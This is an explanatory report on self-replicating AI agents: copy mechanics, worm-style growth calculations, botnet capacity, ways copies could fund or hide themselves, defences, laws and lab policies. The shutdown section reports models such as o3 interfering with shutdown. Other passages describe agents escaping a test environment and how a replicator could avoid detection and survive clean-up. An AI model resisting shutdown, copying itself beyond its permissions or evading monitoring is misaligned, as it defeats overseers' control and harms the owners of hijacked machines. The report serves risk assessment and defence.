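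Some writers on AI risk use the term "personality self-replicator" for an agent that copies such files to another machine and starts them there. The files are more than two million times smaller than the 119 gigabytes that Air and colleagues' largest agent had to move. They transfer in about a second, are too small to attract attention by their size, and don't require a graphics processor on the receiving machine. An agent that can rent a small server and install ordinary software already has most of the skills it needs to copy itself this way.

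However, such an agent depends on the company that runs its model, and somebody has to pay for every call. The company may also replace the model, and the new one might refuse a copying goal that the old one accepted. The agent could switch to another provider, or eventually to an open-weight model on its own hardware, which would make it much like an agent that copies its weights. For now, only fairly expensive models can work unsupervised for long, and their training makes them less likely to spread without permission. Users also complain that these agents tend to stop and ask before doing anything.

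Selection could act on these files more easily than on ordinary program code, because a language model can still follow instructions that have been rewritten, shortened or misspelled. An agent could also revise its own files on purpose before passing them on.

So far this is mostly a forecast, and there seems to be no well-documented case of such agents spreading out of human control. Apparent cases can also be misleading. Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million of them in early 2026, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human account holders were behind them. People could post as any agent, so a person might well have written a post in which an agent announced that it had escaped.

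### Whether an AI has spread with its own weights

As of early December 2026, no AI that carries its own weights is publicly known to have spread outside a laboratory. The full copying experiments all ran on machines that researchers had prepared, and Anthropic has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* points out.

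How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to notice. They noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded their machines. If it had copied itself as sparingly as Morris intended, it might have gone undetected for much longer. People tend to discover a botnet when it attacks somebody, and many owners of the television boxes that Kimwolf infected didn't know anything was wrong. An AI that copied itself and did nothing else would give people fewer chances to find it, though moving and running a large model would leave traces.

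The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no large population of such AIs is active, but much weaker evidence against a few copies running on neglected servers. It doesn't show how many people have tried, because people have little reason to report a self-copying agent that soon crashed, and good reason to keep quiet about one that broke the law.

Nobody can work out a success rate from the known cases. *The Graveyard*, a page on the platform build or die, where agents run on a deposit, lists 66 agents that ran out of money or whose users shut them down. One lasted 653 cycles and another only seven. Without the number still running, readers can't tell whether the list records a complete failure or the early losses in a fairly successful experiment.

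## Calculations of how far copies could spread on limited resources

Outside a laboratory, researchers can seldom count a program's copies or tell how fast they multiply. They came close with Code Red and Slammer, two computer worms of the early 2000s. The equation that describes the growth of those worms also gives rough limits on the spread of an AI that copies itself.

### The growth equation

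Let N be the number of copies running and K the number that the available hosts can carry. Let r be the growth rate, meaning the number of new copies that each copy makes per hour (or per day) while free hosts are plentiful. Then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

The left side is the speed at which the population grows. N copies that each make r new ones an hour would add rN an hour, but some of their attempts hit a host that already has a copy. When a quarter of the hosts are full, a quarter of the attempts fail for this reason. While N is small, the population doubles about every 0.69/r hours. Growth slows as the hosts fill, and the population levels off at K.

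Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a growth equation for Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They assumed that the number of vulnerable servers stayed fixed, that every infected server worked at the same speed and picked its targets at random, and that nobody cleaned an infected server. The equation fit the data best with a growth rate of about 1.8 per hour, or a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, although Staniford and Weaver also worked on that study. Growth rates are evidently hard to estimate, even for a worm that spread openly to more than 359,000 machines in a day.

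An earlier version of Code Red had a bug that made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated the work of old ones, so the number of copies grew linearly and never became large. AI copies with identical weights and notes could repeat each other's work in the same way. Guan and colleagues' harness avoided this by having each agent reserve its target.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It fitted into a single 404-byte message and could send the next one without waiting for a reply. At that doubling rate, one copy would become 75,000, roughly the number of machines it infected, in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

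Its growth fell below what the equation predicted after about three minutes. There were still machines to infect, but the copies had filled the network links with their own traffic and were competing for the remaining bandwidth. A population can therefore reach another limit, such as bandwidth, before it reaches K.

### Adding removal

Copies also disappear, because owners delete them, machines break or somebody pulls out a plug. If a fraction m of the copies disappears each day, the equation becomes

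dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN.

When copies last L days on average, m is 1/L. The population can grow only if r is greater than m, meaning the average copy makes more than one new copy before it disappears. If r is smaller, the population shrinks even when every other host is free. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's October experiments, compares this with an epidemic, which dies out once patients infect fewer than one other person each on average.

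If r is greater than m and cleaned hosts can be infected again, the population levels off at K(1 − m/r). If owners also fix the flaw, K falls, and a worm that picks addresses at random will find targets less often, so r falls too. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July and resumed on 1 August with r at only 0.7 an hour. Staniford and colleagues infer from this that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime.

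### An AI that doubles every three days

A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 104 billion bits, or 13 gigabytes. Sending it at 20 megabits a second takes 5,200 seconds, or about 87 minutes. The 404-byte Slammer worm would take less than a thousandth of a second on the same connection.

Real files are somewhat bigger. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 26.54 billion parameters, according to DreamFoundries' *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it MLX 8-bit*, and 4-bit versions usually keep some weights at higher precision. FINAL-Bench distributes a 4-bit version that is 17 gigabytes, which would take 113 minutes to transfer.

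Sending the file is quick compared with the 71 to 150 hours that Gemma 4, running on television boxes, would need to set up a model on a new device. A doubling time of three days is therefore near the fast end of that range. Anthropic's researchers expect "a doubling time of days", as quoted by NDTV.

If there is room for 133,000 copies and nobody removes any, doubling every three days gives a growth rate r of about 0.23 a day. Starting from one copy, the population fills half the room in about 51 days, or 17 doubling times, and reaches 99% after another 20 days. With ten times as much room, reaching the halfway point would take only ten days longer. The time needed to fill the hosts therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the number of hosts.

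Removal changes the result completely. The table shows what happens for different average lifetimes.

| Average life of a copy | New copies each makes while hosts are plentiful | Where the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.92 | 0 |
| 5 days | 1.16 | about 18,000 |
| 8 days | 1.85 | about 61,000 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | about 114,000 |

If copies last four days on average, the population halves about every 37 days until none are left. If they last five days, it can sustain 18,000 copies. The threshold for survival is about 4.3 days, but estimates of the doubling time are much too rough to show whether a real population would be above or below it.

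Luck also matters at the start. If copies last eight days on average, a line that begins with a single copy still has about a 54% chance of dying out (m/r in this simple model), because the first few copies may all disappear before they reproduce. If a builder started ten independent copies, the chance of all ten lines dying out would be about 0.2%.

Four days seems less pessimistic given that Anthropic split each copy across 15 boxes and the model cannot run with any box missing. If each box stays connected and infected for 60 days on average, and failures are independent, the first of the 15 will drop out after an average of four days. Wallstreetcn is right that unplugging a box would not disrupt the network as a whole, but the copy using that box would stop unless it had a spare ready to take over.

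The split might also slow copying. If a copy had to work out the installation from scratch on each of 15 boxes, at 71 hours a box, making one new copy would take 44 days, and filling half the room would take about two years. But many cheap boxes are nearly identical, so an agent could save its solution as a script and reuse it. Tom's Hardware suggests a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles only unexpected problems. The number of copies might then double much faster than every three days, at least until the worm ran out of familiar boxes.

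### Copies that fit anywhere and copies that can do the work

A smaller model fits on more machines, which raises K, but it makes more mistakes, which lowers r, so a builder who wants many copies has to weigh the two when choosing a size. The table shows how long each model takes to send at 20 megabits a second, assuming 4-bit storage for the two smallest.

| Model | File size | Time to send | Where it can run | Result in copying tests |
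|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes | Two or more 4 GB television boxes | Could set up a model but not complete the whole process |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 GB | 87 minutes | 15 television boxes | Could not complete the whole process |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 13 hours | Two data-centre processors | Copied itself in 19% of attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | Over 1,000 GB | Over 4.6 days | A large server | Completed the process, but installed a smaller model |

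These tests differed in difficulty, so the last column is only a rough guide. Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the size of Gemma 4, copied itself, but only between machines with data-centre processors. Such a model might also be able to copy itself on weaker hardware if it had weeks to work undetected.

At the other extreme, *The Next Ecology*, a LessWrong post, estimates that running one of the most capable models takes a cluster of processors worth about a million dollars. Few people own such a cluster, and those who do probably know what is running on it.

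A worm can avoid part of the trade-off by keeping the model on a few strong hosts that serve the weaker ones, as in the design by Guan and colleagues. They stress that each further infection costs the worm's builder nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. But each new machine that relies on the strong hosts lengthens their queue. Past some point, adding a weak machine such as a television box would slow the rest of the worm down, though adding a data-centre processor would still speed it up.

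### What 133,000 copies would amount to

Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, one for each group of 15 devices. Centrum.cz reports that the devices' combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The published speeds are not quite consistent. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Wallstreetcn gives a total of 80,000, which would require 0.6 tokens a second from each copy. That total is exactly 2,000 tokens a second for each of 40 H100s, so somebody may have calculated it from the number of processors. If an H100 does produce 2,000 tokens a second, the copies running at the speed Anthropic measured would produce only as much as 26 H100s.

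Even 0.39 tokens a second may be too high, because all 15 boxes had the advantage of being on one local network, as Tom's Hardware points out. Kimwolf's devices were in people's homes, and few homes have 15 television boxes, so the model would have to pass its partial results from home to home to produce each token. If each of 15 steps added 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the whole fleet would produce about 40,000 tokens a second.

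These corrections don't change the overall picture. Forty H100s would fill five ordinary servers. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, someone could rent them all for $1,920 a day without hijacking anything. Each copy in the fleet would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, but setting up a model on one new device takes 100,000 tokens or more, so the copies would have little time for anything except copying.

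Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years (one agent working for a year), even at 28 hours each. This objection is weaker than it seems, because 133,000 agents could do that work in 17 days. The main obstacle is getting from one copy to many, which the growth equation already covers. The 28-hour figure is also the fastest time for Qwen3.5-9B, although the fleet would be running Gemma 4. At 71 hours per device, the total rises to about 16,000 agent-years.

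K could be much larger than 133,000. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a botnet that Google said had grown from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025. By Anthropic's method, that many devices could hold 667,000 copies with the combined power of at most 200 H100s. But the botnet doubled about seven times in roughly two years, or once every three to four months, even though it had no large file to send.

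An AI would also have to compete with criminals for hosts. After US authorities broke up another botnet in August 2025, rival operators rushed to take over as many as 95,000 of its machines, and one operator got more than a quarter of them. Hosts that are easy to hijack rarely stay free for long, so a newcomer would find fewer available than the total number of vulnerable devices.

### Copies that pay their way

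An agent could rent the computers it runs on instead of hijacking them. The main analysis of this possibility is METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its scenario, a capable model leaks or its developer releases it, and agents built on it earn money, buy or steal processors, and run more copies on them. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population reaching thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent can do the work of one person.

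As one example of how agents could earn money, METR considered email scams in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. It estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 an hour each, $200 million would rent about 11,400 H100 processors around the clock for a year, enough for about 114,000 copies if ten shared each processor. METR's range is therefore plausible judging by computing costs alone, although a million copies would need almost nine times as much income.

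The growth equation works for these agents too, with money in place of free hosts. Suppose an agent earns e dollars a day and pays c for its host, and a new copy needs s dollars to get started. If the agent saves everything it has left over, then

r = (e − c) / s.

If each copy earned $60 a day, rented its own H100 for $48 a day and gave each new copy a month's rent ($1,440), the number of copies would double about every 83 days. If each copy earned only $40 a day, they would run out of money.

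METR assumed that the agents could take business from experienced criminals, get processors without the large providers stopping them, and hide well enough to keep running. The assumption about income looks the weakest so far. The best of the earning agents described earlier made about $29 a day, and samiopenlife's agent made $50 in 79 days. If ten copies shared a processor, the rent for each would fall to $4.80 a day, so a copy earning $29 would make a profit. But ten copies of a blogging agent would probably not find ten times as many readers. At $29 a day, a model that needs a million-dollar cluster would take about 94 years to earn enough for another one.

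These agents were legal, or at least not openly criminal, while METR's example was fraud. A more capable agent without scruples might earn much more. But like every business built on an open-weight model, it would have to compete with anyone else running the same model. Competition tends to push the price of such an agent's honest work towards the cost of computing, leaving little to spend on new copies. Crime might pay better for a while, but each new copy would compete for the same victims.

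A copy could also stay on rented hardware without paying for it. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes an AI that moves to an outside provider and either pays its own bill or runs on the account of someone who hasn't noticed. A copy on someone else's account needs no income, so c is zero until the customer notices the charges.

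### Amodei's warning and the sceptics

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei was worried about a more capable swarm of the same kind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him as saying that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, and reports that it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei feared that AI would have this ability by some time between March and September 2027, but the essay doesn't predict that a takeover will happen.

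The damage figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is high by past standards. NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017, caused over $10 billion in damage, roughly a twentieth of even the low end of that range. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey in which security experts and forecasters estimated yearly damage from worms. When they assumed that AI had made it widely possible to develop elite attack tools, their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They might give higher figures now, because AI's hacking ability has jumped since the survey.

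Several experts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* think a takeover is unlikely. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the internet's diversity protects it, since billions of devices run different systems and there is "no central switch to flip". Diversity certainly protected against Slammer, which could infect only machines with one particular flaw. It also slows a worm that can work out a new attack for each target, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, but it may not do much to limit how far such a worm eventually spreads.

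John Thickstun of Cornell University objects that a takeover would need enormous computing power, which depends on scarce and restricted chips. The figures for hijacked television boxes support him. Anthropic estimates that one H100 chip is equivalent to at least 50,000 of these boxes, so even several hundred million would match only a modest data centre. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, more bluntly called Anthropic's October post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration".

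The sceptics could still be wrong, because by the same ratio a replicator that broke into a single server with eight H100s would gain as much computing power as it could get from 400,000 boxes. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has suggested that a botnet might break into data centres to speed up its growth, though the company has not shown this happening. The Indian Express quotes the company's view that a more realistic worst case would be a swarm of different models on different kinds of hardware. The calculations for television boxes are therefore little guide to how far a replicator could spread if it can get into data centres, and nobody has published a measured growth rate for one.

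A swarm could also take over many machines without running a model on any of them. Kimwolf controlled about two million devices with ordinary malware, and a group of capable agents could write something similar and direct it from a few powerful servers. Amodei's warning is more plausible if it refers to this kind of takeover, because the hijacked machines would not need to run the model. But the AI would have made hardly any copies of itself, and anyone who found those servers could switch it off, even if the malware remained on the other machines.

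## Evidence on whether people could stop it or prevent its being built

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can stop every instance by turning off the servers, but nobody can do that once copies run on many different people's machines. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm had no single point of control whose removal would halt it. The Straits Times reports a similar warning from Anthropic about models that might spread across household devices.

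Missing even a few copies matters, because those few can multiply again. Suppose a clean-up has an independent 99% chance of removing each of 1,000 running copies. On average, ten would survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the ten survivors double every three days, they will be back to 1,000 in about 20 days. Defenders therefore have to keep removing copies, or change the machines so that copies can't return.

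A population of self-copying AIs with no off switch can still depend on a model that runs in only a few places. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run its model on only five machines, and cleaning those would have left the others unable to do anything new. Agents made of a few text files stop when the company that runs their model cuts them off. Defenders would have to clean every host only if every host ran its own model.

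### What worked against earlier worms and botnets

The WannaCry worm spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows machines in May 2017. Each new copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address. When the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it, new copies got an answer and stopped. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, using a delete command that the program already accepted from its server. Both remedies relied on the program responding to an outside signal, and someone who wanted a program to copy itself at all costs would presumably leave out that feature.

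Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, shows how long copies can last when somebody has to clean each machine. Defenders took over the web addresses it used to get instructions, and its makers abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without instructions wasn't worth removing, and they might take the same view of an AI that only copied itself.

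Clean-up can go much faster. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, followed 220 customers with Mirai-infected devices at a European internet provider. The provider quarantined some of them, limiting them to 41 approved websites and showing them a page on how to remove the infection. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined infections were gone. Emailing customers advice worked no better than not notifying them.

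Between 58% and 74% of infections also went away in the groups that received no notice from the provider, probably because Mirai is stored in a device's working memory and restarting the device removes it. An AI whose files are on the device's storage might survive a restart, so defenders shouldn't count on restarts to remove it.

Only 5% of the customers who got rid of the Mirai malware had another infection in the next five months. In the laboratory, Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Some customers tried to clean an infected camera by running antivirus software on their PCs, and the camera still ended up clean.

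If infections disappear at a steady rate, clearing 92% in 14 days means an infection lasts about 5.5 days on average. In the growth equation, that rate of clearance would not be quite fast enough to eliminate whole copies that double every three days and have room for 133,000. Their population would settle at about 29,000. But a copy split across 15 television boxes would lose its first box after about nine hours, long before it could set up another copy, so quarantine on this scale would probably wipe out that kind of replicator.

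Quarantining infected customers requires the provider to know who they are. The provider in the study relied on a daily list of infected addresses. Monitoring of unused internet addresses, which nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, detected about 150 infected addresses on its network each day, around ten times as many as the list contained. That monitoring worked because Mirai constantly searches the internet for new victims in a recognisable way. An AI that approached a few carefully chosen machines a day would be much harder to detect.

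Providers also have little reason to use quarantine, because it leads to support calls and annoyed customers while most of the benefit goes to whoever the botnet would have attacked. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* describes quarantine as effective but costly and difficult to scale. Çetin and colleagues likewise expect weak incentives to limit its use.

### Which defences carry over to an agent that adapts

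More than 87% of the devices infected with Mirai were on consumer broadband networks, and only about 0.2% were at hosting companies. An AI that needs data-centre processors would have to run mostly in data centres, where Mirai was rare. That should help defenders, because a cloud company controls its own hardware, has a billing record for each customer and can turn off a rented machine in minutes. Identity checks may also keep out an agent that has no human accomplice.

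Patching helps less against an agent that can look for another flaw once the owner has fixed the first. Owners also have to patch faster. They had about two months to install a patch before WannaCry caused widespread damage, but they may have only days against a worm that reads public notices of new flaws, as Guan and colleagues' did.

Default passwords are easier to regulate. Since April 2024, British law has banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices, which blocks the method Mirai used to break in. The ban doesn't cover devices already in people's homes, many of which will never get an update. It will also be less of an obstacle to an agent that can try other ways in than it would be to Mirai.

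Dividing up a network should carry over better, because it doesn't depend on predicting the attack. In Guan and colleagues' test network, every machine could reach every other, which they call a worst case. They recommend splitting networks into small segments and requiring fresh proof of permission for each connection. If a company divides 1,000 machines into 20 equal segments, a worm that gets into one segment can reach only 50 machines until it finds a way into another. It may find one, but it has to do so again for each segment, and defenders can notice its failed attempts.

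These agents are also slow, which gives defenders time. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Slammer, by contrast, infected most of its victims in ten minutes, before anyone could react. But the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to Air and colleagues, and faster models will shorten the time a worm needs to spread.

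Detecting the copying in time may matter more than any single barrier. The test worm left regular traces that monitoring software could look for, but Guan and colleagues stress that this was because they had left out any means of concealment. Moving a 119-gigabyte model is easy to notice on a home connection, but less so in a data centre. Running such a model keeps a processor busy for days, which the owner of an expensive server ought to notice.

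People can also miss a lot of activity on machines they are supposed to be watching. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. The press release argues for a ban, and the agents weren't copying themselves onto strangers' machines. Still, OpenAI had better access to those agents than a small business would have to a copy on its server.

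Defenders can use AI too. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations have agents test their networks, so that they can fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. In *Import AI 467*, Clark imagines people releasing agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Something similar happened in August 2003, when an unknown person released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia flooded networks with traffic as it searched for machines to fix, and caused outages of its own. A defensive agent that stays on networks whose owners have authorised it avoids that problem, but it can't clean up the neglected machines where copies would last longest.

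### Whether the agent would resist being switched off

In theory, an agent that valued copies of itself above everything would resist shutdown hardest when it was the only copy. Experiments on today's models have tested a simpler situation, in which a shutdown interrupts an ordinary task.

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish at Palisade Research gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models prevented the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

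*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the group's later work, which covered more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. How often the models interfered with shutdown varied widely. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were more likely to disobey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to have higher authority.

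Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, objected that the original instructions were unclear. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them, but not which instruction took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade then tried its own clearer instructions, and most resistance disappeared, though o3 and Grok 4 still interfered in some runs.

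The objection explains much of the original result and makes a survival instinct an unlikely explanation. The models mostly seem to have put finishing a job ahead of an instruction they should have obeyed. That is less reassuring for an AI built to copy itself at all costs, because its builder could tell it that copying comes before shutdown. Changes in wording easily corrected these models, so they might easily misdirect them too. An AI told to keep copying itself would also never finish its job, so it would always be in the situation that led these models to interfere with shutdown.

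The models could interfere with shutdown because the mechanism was software on a machine where they could run commands. An agent can't stop its host's owner from unplugging the machine, and it can't change the settings of network equipment that it has no access to. A reliable shutdown switch therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Owners won't use any switch if they don't know that a copy is there, so a hidden copy would be harder to stop than one that openly resists.

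### Rules that mention self-copying

Several documents are meant to prevent AI from copying itself, or to punish people who release AI that does. They differ mainly in who has to follow them.

| Document | What it says about copying | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement by AI scientists (March 2024) | No AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | None |
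| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of something to ban | None; asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Includes self-replication among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risk | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Doesn't mention it; forbids unauthorised access and damage | Criminal law |
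| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Would ban systems with certain traits, including an ability to hack | A bill before Congress |

The Beijing statement came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. It is strict because it covers what a system is *able* to do. Qwen3.6-27B arguably crossed the line with its chain of four machines, although a person approved the experiment and prepared the machines.

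The wording does not cover an AI that somebody builds to copy itself, because the builder approves of every copy. The owners of the machines it copies itself onto have not approved, and computer crime law protects them without having to define self-replication or AI. Morris's case showed that the law can apply even if the damage was an accident.

That law mostly applies once someone has released the program. An agent that copies itself only across machines its builder owns or rents breaks no rule against unauthorised access. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, also asks its members to outlaw making a program designed mainly for such crimes. This applies only if the maker intends to use it for one, and intent is hard to prove before anything has happened. A conviction also doesn't remove existing copies, as Mirai's many variants show.

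The Global Call asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The American bill described in the same report would go further than the other texts. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists two of these traits, automating AI research and getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. None of these five is self-copying. Sanders and Casar's early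 summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention self-copying either, though under the bill a new agency would supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

An AI that broke into machines to copy itself would probably have the hacking trait, so the bill would ban it anyway, along with many other systems. Reason magazine objects that the sponsors attribute two of the banned traits to today's models, which would make leading companies' current products illegal. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

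Two narrower American proposals do mention self-replication, though neither would forbid it. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to detect and prevent self-replication, self-awareness and ambition in AI. S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the government report on behaviours found in its tests of advanced AI, including self-replication, according to the text on congress.wiki.

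### What the laboratories promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. In October 2024, the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint." If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but no stricter standard would apply automatically. A separate threshold covered models that could automate AI research.

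Replication had therefore stopped being a threshold in the original sense more than a year before Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it listed autonomous replication among the risks it would study but not yet require safeguards for.

There is a reasonable case for this. A model that can copy itself but do little else is a nuisance, because the harm it could do depends largely on its other abilities, such as hacking. Companies that restrict models for their hacking skill will therefore restrict the most worrying replicators too. But the timing was awkward, because the measured ability to replicate was rising steeply over the same period. A model that is only moderately good at hacking can do more damage if it can copy itself, since each copy gets its own chance to succeed.

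### Why these rules bind a lone builder less

Most of these measures target whoever trains a large model. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the proposed American pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. European law uses a similar figure to decide which models it presumes to pose a systemic risk, and the safety chapter of the code covers models in that category.

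A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.6-27B used the same amount, its training took about 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Yet this model copied itself across four machines. A threshold based on training computation tracks general ability fairly well, but it misses small models that are good enough to copy themselves.

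Someone who downloads such a model and adds a harness and a prompt does no training, so the European Commission's guidelines would generally not treat them as the model's provider. The guidelines generally do so only if a modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The American ban on precursor traits would formally cover a lone builder because it forbids anyone to possess such a system, but enforcing it would require finding out what people keep on their own computers.

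Controls at AI companies don't apply to this builder either. A company can refuse a request or close an account when someone uses its model through its servers. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls of this kind would have been irrelevant to their worm, which ran an open-weight model on local hardware. No single company controls the model, the hardware and the harness, so they call for detection systems and regulation that take this into account.

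Secrecy among researchers may be a more practical form of prevention. Guan and colleagues withheld the important parts of their harness from publication and are setting up a process for other researchers to apply for access. They also recommend that independent reviewers check containment plans for experiments like theirs. A capable builder can write another harness, but withholding the code causes some delay. Mirai spread far more widely after its maker published the code.

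### The dispute over open weights

There are good arguments against ending the release of model weights, and some concern safety. Much of the evidence on self-copying, including the work of Air and colleagues, Guan and colleagues, and Hintze, depended on researchers being able to download models and run them in isolation. Without open models, outsiders would have to take the companies' word about what their systems can do. A hospital or a small firm can also use an open model to look for weaknesses in its network without sending private data to another company. Open release also keeps a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on.

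Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models for danger but not to restrict them yet.

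Releasing one more AI that can copy itself between data-centre machines probably adds little risk. Models that can do this are already public, and nobody can recall them. Criminals also have ordinary malware that copies itself faster and more reliably.

A more capable open-weight model could still change the situation, because its developer can't withdraw it after release if it turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight model that matched Claude Opus 4.6 at installing models would make chains of copies much longer. The largest increase in risk would come from a small model that could complete the whole process on cheap household devices, because it could use millions of hosts that current replicators can't. The developer has full control over such a model only until its release, so it should test the model's ability to copy itself before then. Withholding the few models that can copy themselves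 would affect far fewer users than a general ban on open weights, but it would work only if developers in every country did the same.
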